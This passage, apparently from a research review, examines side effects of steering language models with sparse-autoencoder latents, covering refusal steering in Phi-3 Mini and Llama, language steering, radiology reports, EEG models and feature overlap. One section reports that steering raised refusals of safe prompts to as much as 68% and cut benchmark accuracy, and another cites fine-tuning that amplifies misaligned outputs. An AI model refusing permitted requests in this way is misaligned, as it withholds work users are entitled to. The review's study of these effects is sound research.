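Durmus et al. ran no such comparison for gender and age, where a learned connection is less obvious. They also did not steer random latents at the same strength, so age bias scores may simply be easy to change. The other 28 latents provide a partial comparison, and their effects did vary in size, but they were mostly chosen for their connection to similar subjects.

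An overall bias score can hide this kind of problem. *Evaluating feature steering* avoided this by reporting categories separately. *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity* compared pretrained and fine-tuned models and found a more worrying example. Steering against social bias suppressed stereotypical answers in the pretrained models, as intended, but mainly suppressed unrelated answers in the fine-tuned models. The aggregate scores did not show this difference.

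### Losses on unrelated tests

O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, wanted to make Microsoft's small model Phi-3 Mini refuse dangerous requests more often. They trained an autoencoder with 24,576 latents on the residual stream after the sixth layer, then asked the model for a manual on making a Molotov cocktail. Fewer than 100 latents were active on at least two tokens of its refusal. They clamped candidates from among these at 12, compared refusal rates on 250 test prompts, and chose the latent with the strongest and most consistent effect. For the main tests they clamped it at 10 as a compromise and at 12 for the most refusals.

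The table compares these with an instruction in the prompt to consider safety, and with attention steering, which makes some attention heads attend more to that instruction. Refusal rates are for WildGuard prompts. TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, and GSM8K consists of school-level maths problems.

| Phi-3 Mini | Unsafe prompts refused | Safe prompts refused | MMLU | TruthfulQA | GSM8K |
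|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 58.3% | 6.0% | 68.8% | 65.0% | 82.5% |
| Safety instruction | 69.5% | 18.1% | 68.0% | 67.2% | 83.5% |
| Attention steering | 91.6% | 56.4% | 56.3% | 63.8% | 69.1% |
| Refusal latent at 10 | 90.7% | 40.6% | 58.6% | 60.1% | 70.0% |
| Refusal latent at 12 | 96.0% | 68.4% | 36.0% | 53.8% | 35.6% |

It is unsurprising that the steered model refused more safe prompts, since the latent promotes refusal, but its losses on exam questions and maths are harder to explain. O'Brien and colleagues found no refusals among its answers to these tests, and its accuracy fell in every main category of MMLU, including harmless subjects such as mathematics. It also chose option C far more often than any other. The autoencoder's reconstruction error did not cause the losses, because the researchers added the error back before passing the activation on.

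They then tried a latent for Western philosophy, to see whether the losses were specific to refusal. Turning it up made the model bring philosophy into unrelated answers, and it could lower the benchmark scores even more than the refusal latent did. In one answer the model credited Alan Turing with creating the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. The losses therefore do not seem specific to steering for safety. The attention-steering result in the table supports the same conclusion, since that method uses no latents and caused similar losses at a similar refusal rate.

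The philosophy latent was not a random choice, and it came from the same refusal to the same prompt. Clamping random latents to change the activation by the same amount would show whether any change of that size does comparable damage. Strength clearly matters, since raising the clamp value from 10 to 12 added about 5 points to the refusal rate for unsafe prompts and took 23 points off MMLU. In preliminary tests, the output mostly began to change only at clamp values above 10, so the range between too weak and too strong may have been narrow.

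Llama 3.1 8B had a similar result to Phi-3 Mini. Clamping a refusal latent at 2.5 raised refusals of unsafe WildGuard prompts from 60% to 80%, but lowered MMLU from 68% to 59% and TruthfulQA from 69% to 65%. The lower clamp value does not necessarily mean weaker steering, because activation scales differ between autoencoders.

### Correct translations followed by nonsense

Steering the output language makes side effects easier to separate from the intended effect, because a program can identify the language of a text without judging its quality. In *Evaluating the Impact of SAE-based Language Steering on LLM Performance*, Zwirner, Hu and colleagues (2026) looked for latents more active on sentences in German, Spanish, French, Chinese or Japanese than on the same sentences in other languages. They added the decoder direction of one such latent, scaled in proportion to that difference in activity,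 so the steering strength was close to the natural gap between languages. They used Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

In one test, the prompt asked for a translation from English without naming the target language, so the language was set only by steering. The output was in the right language 92% of the time on average, but translation quality was much lower than when the prompt named the language, in all 15 combinations of model and language. For German, BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely a translation matches a reference, fell from 37.6 to 18.3 in Llama 3.1 8B and from 36.2 to 10.0 in Gemma 2 2B.

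These figures exaggerate the damage to translation itself. Zwirner and colleagues found that most of the steered translations were correct, but the models kept writing afterwards. A Spanish translation ended in a long string of repeated digits, and a German one in invented English text about the subject of the original sentence. This extra text lowers the BLEU score. The side effect was largely a failure to stop, which a check of the translation's language or meaning would miss.

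Steering too strongly is unlikely to explain the loss over the range tested. Increasing the strength by 50% improved language accuracy and slightly improved BLEU, while halving it sharply reduced both. However, the steered and baseline conditions also used different prompts, since only the baseline prompt named a language. Adding a random latent with the baseline prompt would have shown how much of the loss came from editing activations, regardless of which latent was added.

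A second test used Llama 3.1 8B, with 100 questions for each of three languages. The model read a passage and a question in English and had to answer in the target language. Among answers in the right language, GPT-4 judged a slightly smaller share correct with steering than with prompting (71% against 75% for German, 55% against 62% for Spanish and 58% against 65% for Chinese). These differences are too small to mean much, and the two methods' percentages cover different sets of questions. Prompting produced only 20 answers in Chinese, so its 65% amounts to 13 correct answers. Combining the two methods raised overall accuracy well above either alone, which suggests that steering left most of the model's ability to answer intact.

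Zwirner and colleagues report the best-performing latent in each case, and in the translation test they judged performance partly by BLEU. A typical language latent may well have worse side effects.

### Counting changes in X-ray reports

Benchmarks reveal a side effect only if it lowers the model's score. Bouzid, Bannur and colleagues (2025), in *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders*, instead compared whole texts written with and without steering. Their model, MAIRA-2, writes the findings section of a chest X-ray report from images and clinical notes. They trained an autoencoder with 16,384 latents on the middle layer of its language model. GPT-4o then described what each latent responded to and tested whether the description predicted when the latent was active. Only 288 descriptions, or 1.8%, scored above 0.75 on a scale where 1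 is perfect.

To look for a best case, the researchers steered 67 latents that had some of the best descriptions. At every token, they added the latent's decoder direction multiplied by 10, or by −10 in a second set of runs. They chose 10 after trying strengths from 1 to 100, because it produced noticeable targeted changes while the reports still looked normal. The full validation set contained 7,906 X-ray studies.

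GPT-4o also acted as the judge, comparing each steered report with the unsteered one. It gave two scores from 0 to 1, one for changes related to the latent's description and one for all other changes in information. It was instructed to ignore differences in wording and order. The researchers counted any score above 0.1 as a change and sorted the reports into those with only on-target changes, only off-target changes, both or neither.

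Off-target changes outnumbered on-target ones. No latent produced purely on-target changes in more than 11.3% of reports. The latent for pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) produced both kinds of change in 27.4%. Across all latents, about 35% of reports showed no change. For some latents, more than half of the reports had off-target changes and almost none had on-target ones. One of these latents responded to statements that a doctor had reported findings immediately by telephone. In one report, steering it added no mention of a phone call but added mentions of a collapsed lung, fluid on the left side and tube tips in the oesophagus.

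Some off-target changes reflect real medical associations. In one report, steering the pleural effusion latent added a small effusion, as intended. It also changed the description of a nearby cloudy area from a possible infection to possible atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung that often accompanies effusion. Bouzid and colleagues judged that most off-target changes had no such explanation.

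The scoring probably inflates the imbalance, though it does not explain the invented findings from the telephone latent. If the original report was brief and the steered one more detailed, every added detail could count as off-target. If the original already described an effusion on both sides, steering the effusion latent could add nothing, and a correct result counted as no change. The threshold was also low, since one of the judge's calibration examples gave an off-target score of 0.2 for omitting a single statement that a problem was absent. The judge's instructions were contradictory as well. The score was described as how far the rest of the report "stayed unchanged", yet 1 was defined as a strong change, although the worked examples made the intended meaning clear.

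Comparing each steered report with the unsteered report on the same patient is a good way to count changes, but it cannot show which changes depend on the chosen latent. The study reports no control in which random latents or directions were steered. In *From Behavior to Mechanism*, ablating a random direction changed most completions, though often only in wording. Some of the new findings in these X-ray reports might likewise have appeared after steering with any vector of the same size.

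Latents that had large effects when pushed one way also tended to have large effects when pushed the other way, with a rank correlation of 0.90 for on-target scores and 0.71 for off-target scores. Bouzid and colleagues take this as a sign that the latents' effects stay roughly linear well below the values at which they normally activate. Crosstalk would produce such a correlation, since its size is the same for α and −α. But the off-target score measures only how much changed. To test for crosstalk, the researchers would have to check whether a finding that appears at +10 tends to disappear at −10. Without that check, the correlation could also mean that the model is more sensitive to some directions than to others.

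Latents that were active more often in the training data had somewhat larger on-target effects, with a correlation of 0.40 across 50 latents. Off-target effects were not significantly related to frequency. The researchers also found that they had trained the autoencoder with its nested groups of latents in the wrong order, which seems to have made the latents slightly less interpretable. They do not expect this to change the steering results much.

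### A comparison with random latents

Random controls matter because a dictionary can score well without having learned much. Shi and colleagues describe autoencoders that did nearly as well as fully trained ones on several common evaluations, even though their directions barely moved from their random starting values during training. Lehn-Schiøler, Kjær and colleagues (2026) included a random control in their measure of the side effects of steering in *Mechanistic Interpretability of EEG Foundation Models via Sparse Autoencoders*. They studied SleepFM, REVE and LaBraM, three transformers trained on electrical recordings of the brain (EEG), using recordings from 3,036 people. Each model had further training to distinguish normal recordings from abnormal ones.

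The researchers steered concepts such as abnormality, age and medication. For each concept, they ranked the latents by how closely their decoder directions matched a direction for the concept. They then clamped a growing fraction f of the latents, starting from the top, to their average values in the group they were steering towards. They used two linear classifiers, or probes, to predict the target concept and one off-target concept from the result. The off-target concept was age when the target was abnormality, and abnormality otherwise. They trained the probes before any clamping and did not update them afterwards.

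A probe's score, the AUROC, is 0.5 when it guesses and 1 when it separates the two groups perfectly. Selectivity is the area between the two curves as f goes from 0 to 1:

Δ = ∫ (AUROC of off-target probe − AUROC of target probe) df

Δ could be large just because the target probe is more fragile and fails first under any damage. The researchers therefore repeated the procedure with latents in random order and subtracted the average Δ of those runs. If the remainder is near zero, steering was no more selective than clamping latents at random.

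The outcome depended on the model and the layer. In the second and third layers of SleepFM, clamping could suppress either age or abnormality while largely sparing the other. In the fourth layer of LaBraM, steering age degraded both readings, as did steering psychiatric medication in the first layer of SleepFM. In REVE, the probes could read abnormality well, but it could not be steered selectively in any of the representative layers. Lehn-Schiøler and colleagues' SleepFM results show that age and disease can be separated in at least one model, although their paper gives the pair as an example of concepts that cannot be. Sex served as a negative control because it was only weakly readable in all three models, which left little for steering to remove.

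This is the strongest control in any of these studies, but it addresses a slightly different question because the researchers clamped many latents at once. In one SleepFM example, they had to clamp 164 of 1,024 latents to bring an abnormal recording's frequency spectrum into the normal range. The random sets contained the same number of latents as the ranked ones, but clamping them may have moved the activation by a different amount. The researchers also checked only one off-target concept per experiment, using a probe rather than the model's own output.

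Lehn-Schiøler and colleagues warn that clamping a latent can make the readings of other concepts collapse, even if the latent was active for only one clinical concept. They had favoured dictionary sizes that gave more of these single-concept latents, on the assumption that these would be safe to edit. They leave it to future work to test whether choosing sizes by selectivity under steering would be safer.

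## Whether overlap between features predicts the side effects

If crosstalk causes the side effects of steering, latents whose directions overlap more with others should cause more of them. Researchers can compute the angles between decoder directions before steering, then check whether they predict the side effects. Duan tested whether latents with close neighbours affect more latents in later layers. Gong, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Signal in the Noise*, tested whether steering along one latent pushes a model's predictions towards the topic of another latent that overlaps with it. Both studies found that overlap matters in some models. But part of the relationship may come from how dictionaries divide up concepts, and part from features that overlap because they are related.

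### Crowded latents and the latents they move

Duan steered 300 latents in each of four models: GPT-2-small, Pythia-70M, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. He used 48-token passages from Wikipedia and left out latents that were almost never or almost always active. For each latent, he included passages where it was highly active, passages where it was barely active or inactive, and random passages. He pushed each latent by one unit at the last token and counted how many latents in the later layer's panel changed by more than 0.05.

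He had already computed a set of statistics for every latent. The one closest to the idea of overlap is crowding, the average overlap between a latent's decoder direction and its K nearest neighbours in the dictionary, ignoring signs:

crowding of f = (1/K) Σ |cos(d_f, d_g)|, summed over the K nearest latents g

The other geometric statistics were the lengths of the decoder and encoder vectors and the angle between them. He also recorded how often and how strongly each latent was active, which latents were active alongside it, and its direct effect on the logits (the output scores), which is the change its decoder direction would make if later layers were skipped. He then used a regression on these statistics to predict the count for latents not used to fit it. The table gives the rank correlation between predicted and actual counts, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no better than chance.

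| Statistics used | GPT-2-small | Pythia-70M | Gemma-2-2B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowding alone | 0.433 | −0.054 | 0.172 | not given |
| All geometry | 0.512 | 0.087 | 0.329 | 0.540 |
| Direct effect on output scores | 0.056 | 0.588 | −0.039 | 0.511 |
| Activation strength | 0.301 | 0.019 | 0.293 | 0.247 |
| Everything except activation strength | 0.556 | 0.613 | 0.381 | 0.631 |

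The results for GPT-2-small fit the crosstalk prediction best. Crowding was the strongest single predictor in that model. Its plain correlation with the count was 0.466, so it accounts for about a fifth of the variation in how latents rank (0.466² ≈ 0.22).

In Pythia-70M, crowding did not predict the count, and the direct effect on output scores was the best single predictor, as it was in Llama-3.1-8B. The direct effect may have predicted well in Pythia-70M because the second autoencoder was on the model's last layer, just before the output. In Gemma-2-2B, the strongest single result concerned a different outcome from the number of latents moved. The length of a latent's encoder vector predicted how consistent the latent's effect was across passages. Duan concludes that side effects are predictable but that no single property of a latent governs them in every model.

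A near-zero correlation between crowding and side effects does not rule out crosstalk. If a dictionary's directions were spread evenly, every latent would have the same total overlap with the others, so crowding would explain none of the differences between latents, even if overlap caused every side effect. A high correlation is also weaker support than it looks, because crowding is only one number per latent. The crosstalk equation also predicts which latents should move and in which direction, and those predictions are more distinctive.

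### The size of the effect

Some latents strongly affect everything, so they will move many other latents whatever their angles. Duan controlled for this when predicting whether steering changes the logits in the same direction in different passages (consistency). He first removed the part of the consistency score that effect size, push and natural activity could explain. The statistics still predicted what was left in GPT-2-small (0.56), Pythia-70M (0.49) and Llama-3.1-8B (0.37), and less well in Gemma-2-2B (0.24).

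He did not apply this correction to the number of latents moved, so the figure of 0.466 for GPT-2-small may partly reflect effect size. For comparison, in Llama-3.1-8B geometry predicted the raw count at 0.54 but the count per unit of effect at only 0.27, and it predicted effect size itself at 0.73.

The decoder vectors in Llama-3.1-8B differ in length, so adding one with α = 1 moves the activation further for some latents than for others. At a given angle between rⱼ and d, the crosstalk α(rⱼ·d) also grows with the length of d. Decoder length alone had a correlation of 0.73 with effect size and 0.41 with the count, so some of the apparent effect of geometry in this model comes from larger changes to the activation. In the other three models, the decoder vectors all had the same length.

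Latents with close neighbours seem to have stronger effects in at least some models. In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) chose latents that were more active on safety-related prompts than on neutral text, and increased the strength of each one until the model's refusal rate rose by 10 percentage points. At layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, latents with closer neighbours needed less strength (correlation −0.546). The relationship was weaker at the same layer of Gemma-2-2B (−0.288) and in Llama-3.1-8B (about −0.2).

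Khan and colleagues attribute this to crosstalk that happens to help. Steering one latent also pushes its neighbours, and if these promote refusal too, the pushes add up. Khan and colleagues did not measure off-target effects. But if crowded latents have more effect per unit of push, steering them at a fixed α of 1 should also move more latents, so controlling for effect size is especially important in a test like Duan's.

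### Choosing cleaner latents in advance

Duan also checked whether the statistics could pick out latents with fewer side effects. He trained a regression on some of the latents to predict a score that was higher when steering had consistent effects and moved fewer latents per unit of effect. He then ranked the remaining latents, kept those with middling predicted effect sizes, and steered the top and bottom groups on new passages.

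In GPT-2-small, he used geometry alone to predict which latents would be clean to steer and which would be messy. Steering a latent he predicted to be clean moved 12.1 latents on average, 20% fewer than the 15.1 for one he predicted to be messy. Per unit of effect, the difference shrank to 13% (3.49 against 4.01), with randomly chosen latents in between at 3.83. The difference between the two predicted groups was statistically significant under the more lenient of two corrections for multiple testing but not under the stricter one. It was no longer significant when he doubled the steering strength.

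Selecting features reduced side effects most clearly in Llama-3.1-8B. When the selection used everything except activation strength, the clean group moved about a quarter fewer latents per unit of effect than the messy group (0.209 against 0.281), and the two groups had almost identical effect sizes. When it used geometry alone, the reduction was smaller and was not statistically significant after correction. Selection produced no reliable reduction in Pythia-70M and only a 4% reduction in Gemma-2-2B.

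Duan then repeated the Llama-3.1-8B experiment with dictionaries of about 128,000 latents instead of 32,000, using the same model, layers and texts. The statistics still predicted the outcomes well overall, but choosing latents by them no longer reliably reduced side effects. With geometry alone, the supposedly clean group did slightly worse than the messy one (0.270 against 0.254), though this small difference could be chance. Duan had changed both the dictionary that supplied the steering directions and the one used to count side effects, so it is unclear which change mattered more. Either way, the usefulness of geometry depended on the dictionary as well as the network.

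### Why crowding may describe the dictionary

The average crowding in GPT-2-small was 0.39, much higher than random directions would produce. In its 768-dimensional residual stream, two random directions typically overlap by about 0.036, and even the closest of 25,000 random directions would overlap with a given one by only about 0.15. In all four models, the average crowding was between 8 and 17 times the typical overlap of random directions.

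Crowding therefore mainly measures whether a latent belongs to a cluster of unusually similar directions. Because it averages over only the nearest neighbours, it leaves out nearly all of the thousands of tiny overlaps that must occur when a network has more features than dimensions.

Some clusters of features may exist only in the autoencoder's dictionary. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) describes how autoencoders split one broad concept into several similar latents. A wider dictionary allows more of this splitting, so choosing more latents can make the same network's features look more crowded.

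Splitting could also produce Duan's correlation without any crosstalk between different concepts. Suppose the first dictionary splits a concept into ten similar latents, and the dictionary at the later layer does the same. Steering one of the ten will probably move all the corresponding latents at the later layer. Many of these changes will be counted as off-target, even though only the intended concept changed. Ruling this out would require grouping latents with similar meanings before counting.

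In *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery*, Droste, Adriano and colleagues (2026) compared decoder directions pair by pair. They studied one layer of Pythia-160M, where a feed-forward sublayer adds an update to the residual stream. They trained separate dictionaries on the stream before the layer, the update, and the stream after the layer, then looked for cases where a latent in the earlier stream and a latent in the update together predicted a latent in the later stream. They then switched off the update latent's contribution and counted the effect as strong if the predicted latent changed by at least two of its standard deviations.

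Of 262,735 such combinations, 38,125 had a strong effect. When the update latent and the latent it predicted overlapped by at least 0.7, the effect was strong 70% of the time, compared with 14% for the rest. But these high-overlap cases made up only 6% of all strong effects. In 62% of the strong effects, the predicted latent had an overlap below 0.4 with each of the two latents that predicted it. In Gemma-3-4B that share was 19%, though Droste and colleagues tested only the 30,000 highest-ranked combinations there.

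A large overlap is a good sign that one latent affects another, but looking only at large overlaps misses most of the strong effects. Some of the missed effects may still be crosstalk, because an overlap of 0.2 can transmit a large change if the latent is very active. The experiment also concerns updates that the model makes in ordinary use, many of which are presumably useful, so it tests how well overlap reveals influence in general, of which side effects are only one part.

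### Steering towards an unrelated topic

Gong and colleagues tested individual pairs of features in Pythia-70M and GPT-2-small to see whether the features close to a latent are the ones that steering disturbs, which crowding cannot show. They used dictionaries of 32,768 latents with short descriptions written by GPT-4o-mini, and measured similarity in meaning by comparing text embeddings of the descriptions.

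For each target latent, they selected other latents with dissimilar descriptions and sorted them into five bands by their overlap with the target: 0 to 0.1, 0.1 to 0.2, 0.2 to 0.3, 0.3 to 0.4, and above 0.4. They repeated the experiment with four limits on how similar two descriptions could be, from 0.40 down to 0.15. In one layer of Pythia-70M, about 90% of all pairs fell below the loosest limit, but only 14% fell below the strictest.

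They then needed texts in which the target could plausibly come next. Another model, DeepSeek-V3, wrote sentences that stop just before a word associated with the target latent, such as "She reached into the basket and grabbed" for "apple". Gong and colleagues steered along the other latent and measured how far the predictions for the next token moved towards the target's words:

c = Σ P(t) × (similarity of token t to the closest of the target's words)

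Here P(t) is the probability of token t, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. A rise in c means the model assigns more probability to words whose meanings are closer to the target's.

The rise was larger when the two latents overlapped more, under all four limits. The researchers also steered along random latents as a baseline. The trend held in a regression that controlled for the similarity of the descriptions, the score before steering and the type of layer component. This result is closer to the crosstalk prediction than Duan's, because it links the overlap of a particular pair to a change in a particular topic.

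The way the researchers chose the steering strength makes the result harder to interpret. For every sentence, they tried strengths from −20 to 20 and recorded the one that raised the target's score the most. The figures therefore describe the largest effect a latent can have on the target, and steering at a fixed strength would usually have a smaller effect. Choosing the best strength for each sentence also favours any direction that changes the output a lot, even if the change is not specifically towards the target.

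Because negative strengths counted too, the experiment did not test the sign of crosstalk. If steering at −10 along a latent with a positive overlap raised the target, the result would contradict the crosstalk equation but still count as a success in these averages.

Effects were also about a hundred times weaker in GPT-2-small than in Pythia-70M. Gong and colleagues suspected that many of their targets in GPT-2-small were latents that barely affect the output. They reran the experiment with only targets whose own direction raised the score, which cut the gap to about tenfold. Gemma-2-2B is deeper than GPT-2-small, but its effects were between those of the other two models, so depth alone does not explain the difference. On a second measure, the total probability of the target's own words, the three models had similar results in the high-overlap bands.

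By contrast, Duan found that crowding predicted side effects best in GPT-2-small and not at all in Pythia-70M. The two findings are compatible because Duan's correlation concerns how latents differ in the number of others they move, while the experiment on pairs measures how far the output shifts towards one topic. Still, neither model gives strong support on both measures.

The high-overlap bands also contain only a small share of pairs. In the same layer of Pythia-70M, 85.5% of pairs had an overlap below 0.1. A side effect that grows with overlap may be easy to demonstrate at an overlap of 0.4 but hardly matter for most pairs, unless many small effects add up.

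### Gradient directions

Gong and colleagues also built the steering direction from gradients. They ran the model on text where the other latent was highly active and computed the gradient of the most activating token with respect to the layer's neurons. Steering along this gradient changed the output about ten times as much as steering along the decoder direction. But the effect no longer grew with overlap, and the target's own gradient raised the target's score less than the gradients of other latents did.

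The flat relationship is consistent with the crosstalk equation, because the bands sorted latents by the angle between two decoder directions, and a gradient computed from a token can point in a completely different direction. The result shows that steering can greatly shift predictions towards an apparently unrelated topic without decoder overlap explaining the shift. If a target's own gradient works less well than the others, part of the measured shift is probably a general disturbance of the output.

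The researchers also built gradient directions for two larger models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, using words associated with pairs of latents that appeared in both small models. After adjusting the steering strength, they could raise words for locations, names and emotions into the ten most likely tokens more than 95% of the time. This shows that the steering works in larger models, but it is weak evidence about overlap because the effect of gradient directions did not depend on overlap in the small models.

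### Are the overlapping pairs really unrelated?

The argument from unrelated pairs assumes that the latents' descriptions capture any connection between them. If the descriptions miss one, a side effect between the two latents may come from something the network learned. Gong and colleagues tested this in two ways.

First, they used GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-V3 to judge whether the features were connected in 459,229 pairs with an overlap above 0.4, dissimilar descriptions, and counterparts in both small models. At least one judge found a connection in 27.7% of the pairs. The judges often disagreed about which pairs these were, and GPT-5-mini accepted almost three times as many as DeepSeek-V3. The 27.7% is also hard to interpret alone, because a judge that looks for connections will also find some in pairs with little overlap.

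Their second test provides the missing comparison. They matched each of 3,800 feature pairs with an overlap above 0.4 to a pair from the same layer whose descriptions were about equally dissimilar but whose overlap was below 0.1. GPT-5-mini then read the descriptions and example texts for both pairs and chose the pair whose features were more closely related. It chose the overlapping pair 64.3% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

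If the judge picked the overlapping pair whenever it saw a real connection there and guessed otherwise, it would have to see one in about 29% of the comparisons to reach 64.3%. By this rough estimate, a substantial minority of the "unrelated" pairs are probably related. The regression has the same weakness because it controlled for meaning using the similarity of the descriptions, which missed these connections.

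The remaining pairs may not be accidents either. For a pair of latents for playing cards and studies by economists, GPT-5-mini pointed out that "Card" is also an economist's surname. Neither judge found a connection between a latent for New Guinea and one for file formats, but PNG stands for Papua New Guinea and is also a common image format, which might well explain the overlap. Both judges also rejected a pair that joins Beethoven with expressions of frustration. Gong and colleagues suggest that texts about his deafness could have linked the two.

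In a summary for the ICLR 2026 conference, Gong and colleagues argue that superposition in large language models is not random, mainly because similar pairs of features overlap in two separately trained models. Overlaps that depended only on random starting weights should not recur in this way. But a dictionary of 32,768 latents contains about 537 million pairs, so some would match by chance, and the number of shared pairs means little without an estimate of how many chance matches to expect. If the recurrence is real, it points to patterns in the training text that both models learned. The overlaps would then be less accidental, though they could still result from too few dimensions.

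### Overlap between features that occur together

Earlier work on superposition mostly treated overlap between features as a drawback. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) reports that features in toy models overlap mainly when they are not active together, as they do in the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues.

*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) shows why overlap between related features might help a network. The researchers recorded which of 10,000 common words appeared in each chunk of Wikipedia text, then trained a small network to compress these lists into fewer dimensions and reconstruct them. The features are the words, so the researchers knew all of them in advance. Before the ReLU, the network's reading of word i is again the word's own signal plus interference from the other words. The signal is ‖wᵢ‖²fᵢ, where ‖wᵢ‖ is the length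 of the word's direction.

Interference is noise when words occur independently, but words that tend to occur together carry information about one another. In the extreme case, where m dimensions capture all the variation in the data, the best linear network produces interference of exactly (1 − ‖wᵢ‖²)fᵢ, measured relative to the average. If a word's own signal supplies 30% of the correct reading, the words around it supply the other 70%. Real text only approximates this case, so the ReLU still has to remove some false readings.

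In the trained network, "December" helped reconstruct "Christmas" when both were present. The network could hardly reconstruct "Beatles" when it was the only input word, but interference from related words improved its reconstruction in 81% of the test texts that contained it. Words with related meanings formed clusters, especially when the network had few dimensions or when training penalised large weights.

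Prieto and colleagues did not steer their network, but the crosstalk equation implies that adding "December" would raise the reading of "Christmas" in any text. When all twelve months were present, their combined interference on "Christmas" almost cancelled out. Steering adds one month without the others, so its interference is not cancelled.

The small toy models suggested that steering a feature for computer code should disturb recipes more than other code. This larger network suggests the opposite, that the strongest crosstalk should fall on features from similar contexts. Clusters of related latents in real language models fit the second pattern better, but they are not conclusive evidence, because language models have many layers and do far more than reconstruct lists of words.

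### Accidental and meaningful overlap

The results for months show that superposition can also cause overlap between related features. No two month directions in the network were perpendicular, yet a linear decoder could recover the months almost perfectly, which meets the definition of superposition that Shi and colleagues adopted from Prieto's work. When the researchers gave the network more dimensions, the months moved towards perpendicular directions and their circular arrangement disappeared. The overlap reflected the months' meanings, but it arose only because the network had too few dimensions.

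Other overlaps would remain no matter how many dimensions the network had. Prieto and colleagues trained a network to work out where one US city lies relative to another, such as north-west, and it learned to represent the cities' coordinates. Its accuracy was 93% when only the dimensions for coordinates were kept, and 22% when those dimensions were removed. Nearby cities have similar coordinates, so their representations are close together in these dimensions. Steering that moves a city's representation north will also make it more like those of cities further north, whether or not the network is short of dimensions.

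| Reason for the overlap | Do the features occur together? | With enough dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated features share space by accident | Rarely | Overlap disappears |
| Related features support each other's readings, as with "December" and "Christmas" | Often | Overlap disappears |
| Features depend on a common quantity, as with cities and their coordinates | Not necessarily | Overlap remains |

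Side effects between related features are therefore ambiguous, because either of the last two rows can explain them. Side effects between unrelated features are better evidence of superposition, but the comparison by GPT-5-mini suggests that many of the pairs in the steering experiments are related. Sorting pairs by how often the two features occur together in text would be a better check than comparing descriptions. A researcher could then steer pairs with equal overlap and see whether features that never occur together still affect each other.

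Neither of the large tests did this. Duan included statistics on which latents are active together, but in the three smaller models these correlated only weakly with the number of moved latents (0.11 to 0.20). The statistics summarise how many other latents are active alongside a given latent, without identifying which of those also overlap with it.

The same ambiguity affects an argument about fine-tuning. Minegishi and colleagues (2026) propose that fine-tuning a model on one feature also amplifies features with nearby directions, including harmful ones. Much as in the crosstalk equation, if training strengthens a feature by moving activations along its direction, the readings of all features with a positive overlap also rise. In their experiment, filtering the training data reduced misaligned outputs by about a third, from 87 to 57.

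That reduction is useful in practice, but it doesn't show that overlap is the cause. Filtering changes the training data but leaves the existing angles between the model's features in place. Examples close to a harmful feature are also likely to resemble harmful content in meaning, so removing them could help even if accidental overlap played no part. A stronger test would compare training examples whose content is equally harmless and whose features differ only in their overlap with the harmful ones.

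## Side effects that come from choosing or learning the wrong feature

The main alternative to crosstalk as an explanation for side effects is that the researcher steered with the wrong direction. The chosen latent may activate on a concept without causing the model to produce it, or the dictionary may contain only latents that capture part of the concept or mix it with others. These errors can also make crosstalk worse.

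### Latents that detect a concept without producing it

Chalnev, Siu and Conmy (2024), in *Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features*, describe a latent in Gemma-2-2B that is active on the names of months, but only when they follow a day, as in "1st of January". A year often comes next in such text, and steering with the latent makes the model write the digits of years. A researcher who had labelled the latent "months" would record the years as an off-target effect because the label was too broad. They found a similar mismatch when steering with a latent that is active on "say", which increased the activation of another latent for "hello".

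Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, measure detecting and producing separately. They first apply the model's final normalisation and output matrix directly to a latent's decoder direction, as if the later layers did not exist, and list the 20 tokens with the highest scores. Call this list L. The input score is the share of the tokens that most activate the latent, T, that are also in L:

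S_in = (number of tokens in both T and L) / (number of tokens in T)

The output score comes from an intervention. Arad and colleagues run the model on a neutral prompt, "In my experience,", with and without a strong push along the latent. In each case they take the highest-ranked token from L, with probability p and rank r in a vocabulary of size V, and compute

P = (1 − r/V) p

S_out = P(steered) − P(unsteered)

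An output score near 1 means that steering makes one of the latent's own tokens almost certain to come next.

A latent for "primary" in layer 8 had an input score of 0.82 and an output score of 0.000005. Moderate steering had no recognisable effect, and strong steering made the model repeat "school", as if continuing from the word "primary". A latent for "hair" in layer 22 had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and at a suitable strength it produced a coherent sentence about a girl's hair. In samples of 100 latents per layer from Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, high input scores were typical of the first half of the layers, and high output scores were typical of the last third. The few latents that scored highly on both tended to produce words that often accompany the concept. For example, a latent for "contact" made the model write about "lenses".

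### What filtering gains

Arad and colleagues then discarded latents with low output scores and steered with the rest. They counted how many tokens from L appeared in each short generated text. The average rose from 0.5–0.6 with no filter to 1.1–1.4 when they kept only latents with output scores of at least 0.9. Discarding the same number of latents at random brought no significant improvement. Using only the later layers raised the average to about 0.8, so depth accounts for only part of the gain.

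Part of this gain comes from the measure itself, because the same token list defines both the output score and success. The *AxBench* evaluation is more independent, since a judge rates the text against a concept label. There, keeping only latents with output scores of at least 0.1 raised the average score in Gemma-2-9B from 0.29 to 0.55 at layer 20 and from 0.39 to 0.47 at layer 31. These are gains of 86% and 21% over Arad and colleagues' own unfiltered run. The two- to threefold improvement they describe is relative to the lower scores published by the benchmark's creators.

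Neither measure counts unrelated concepts that appear in the text, so these are gains in steering and only indirectly evidence about side effects. There is a simple reason to expect side effects to fall too. Write rₜ for the readout of the target feature and rⱼ for that of another feature j. The crosstalk equation then gives

change in j per unit of change in the target = (rⱼ·d) / (rₜ·d)

Suppose the steering direction d has an overlap of 0.02 with an unrelated feature's readout. If d's overlap with the target's readout is 0.8, raising the target by one unit moves the unrelated feature by 0.025. If that overlap is only 0.1, the same increase takes eight times the steering strength and moves the unrelated feature by 0.2. Choosing a better latent can therefore cut a side effect to an eighth, even if the overlap with the unrelated readout stays at 0.02.

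### Choosing latents from labelled text

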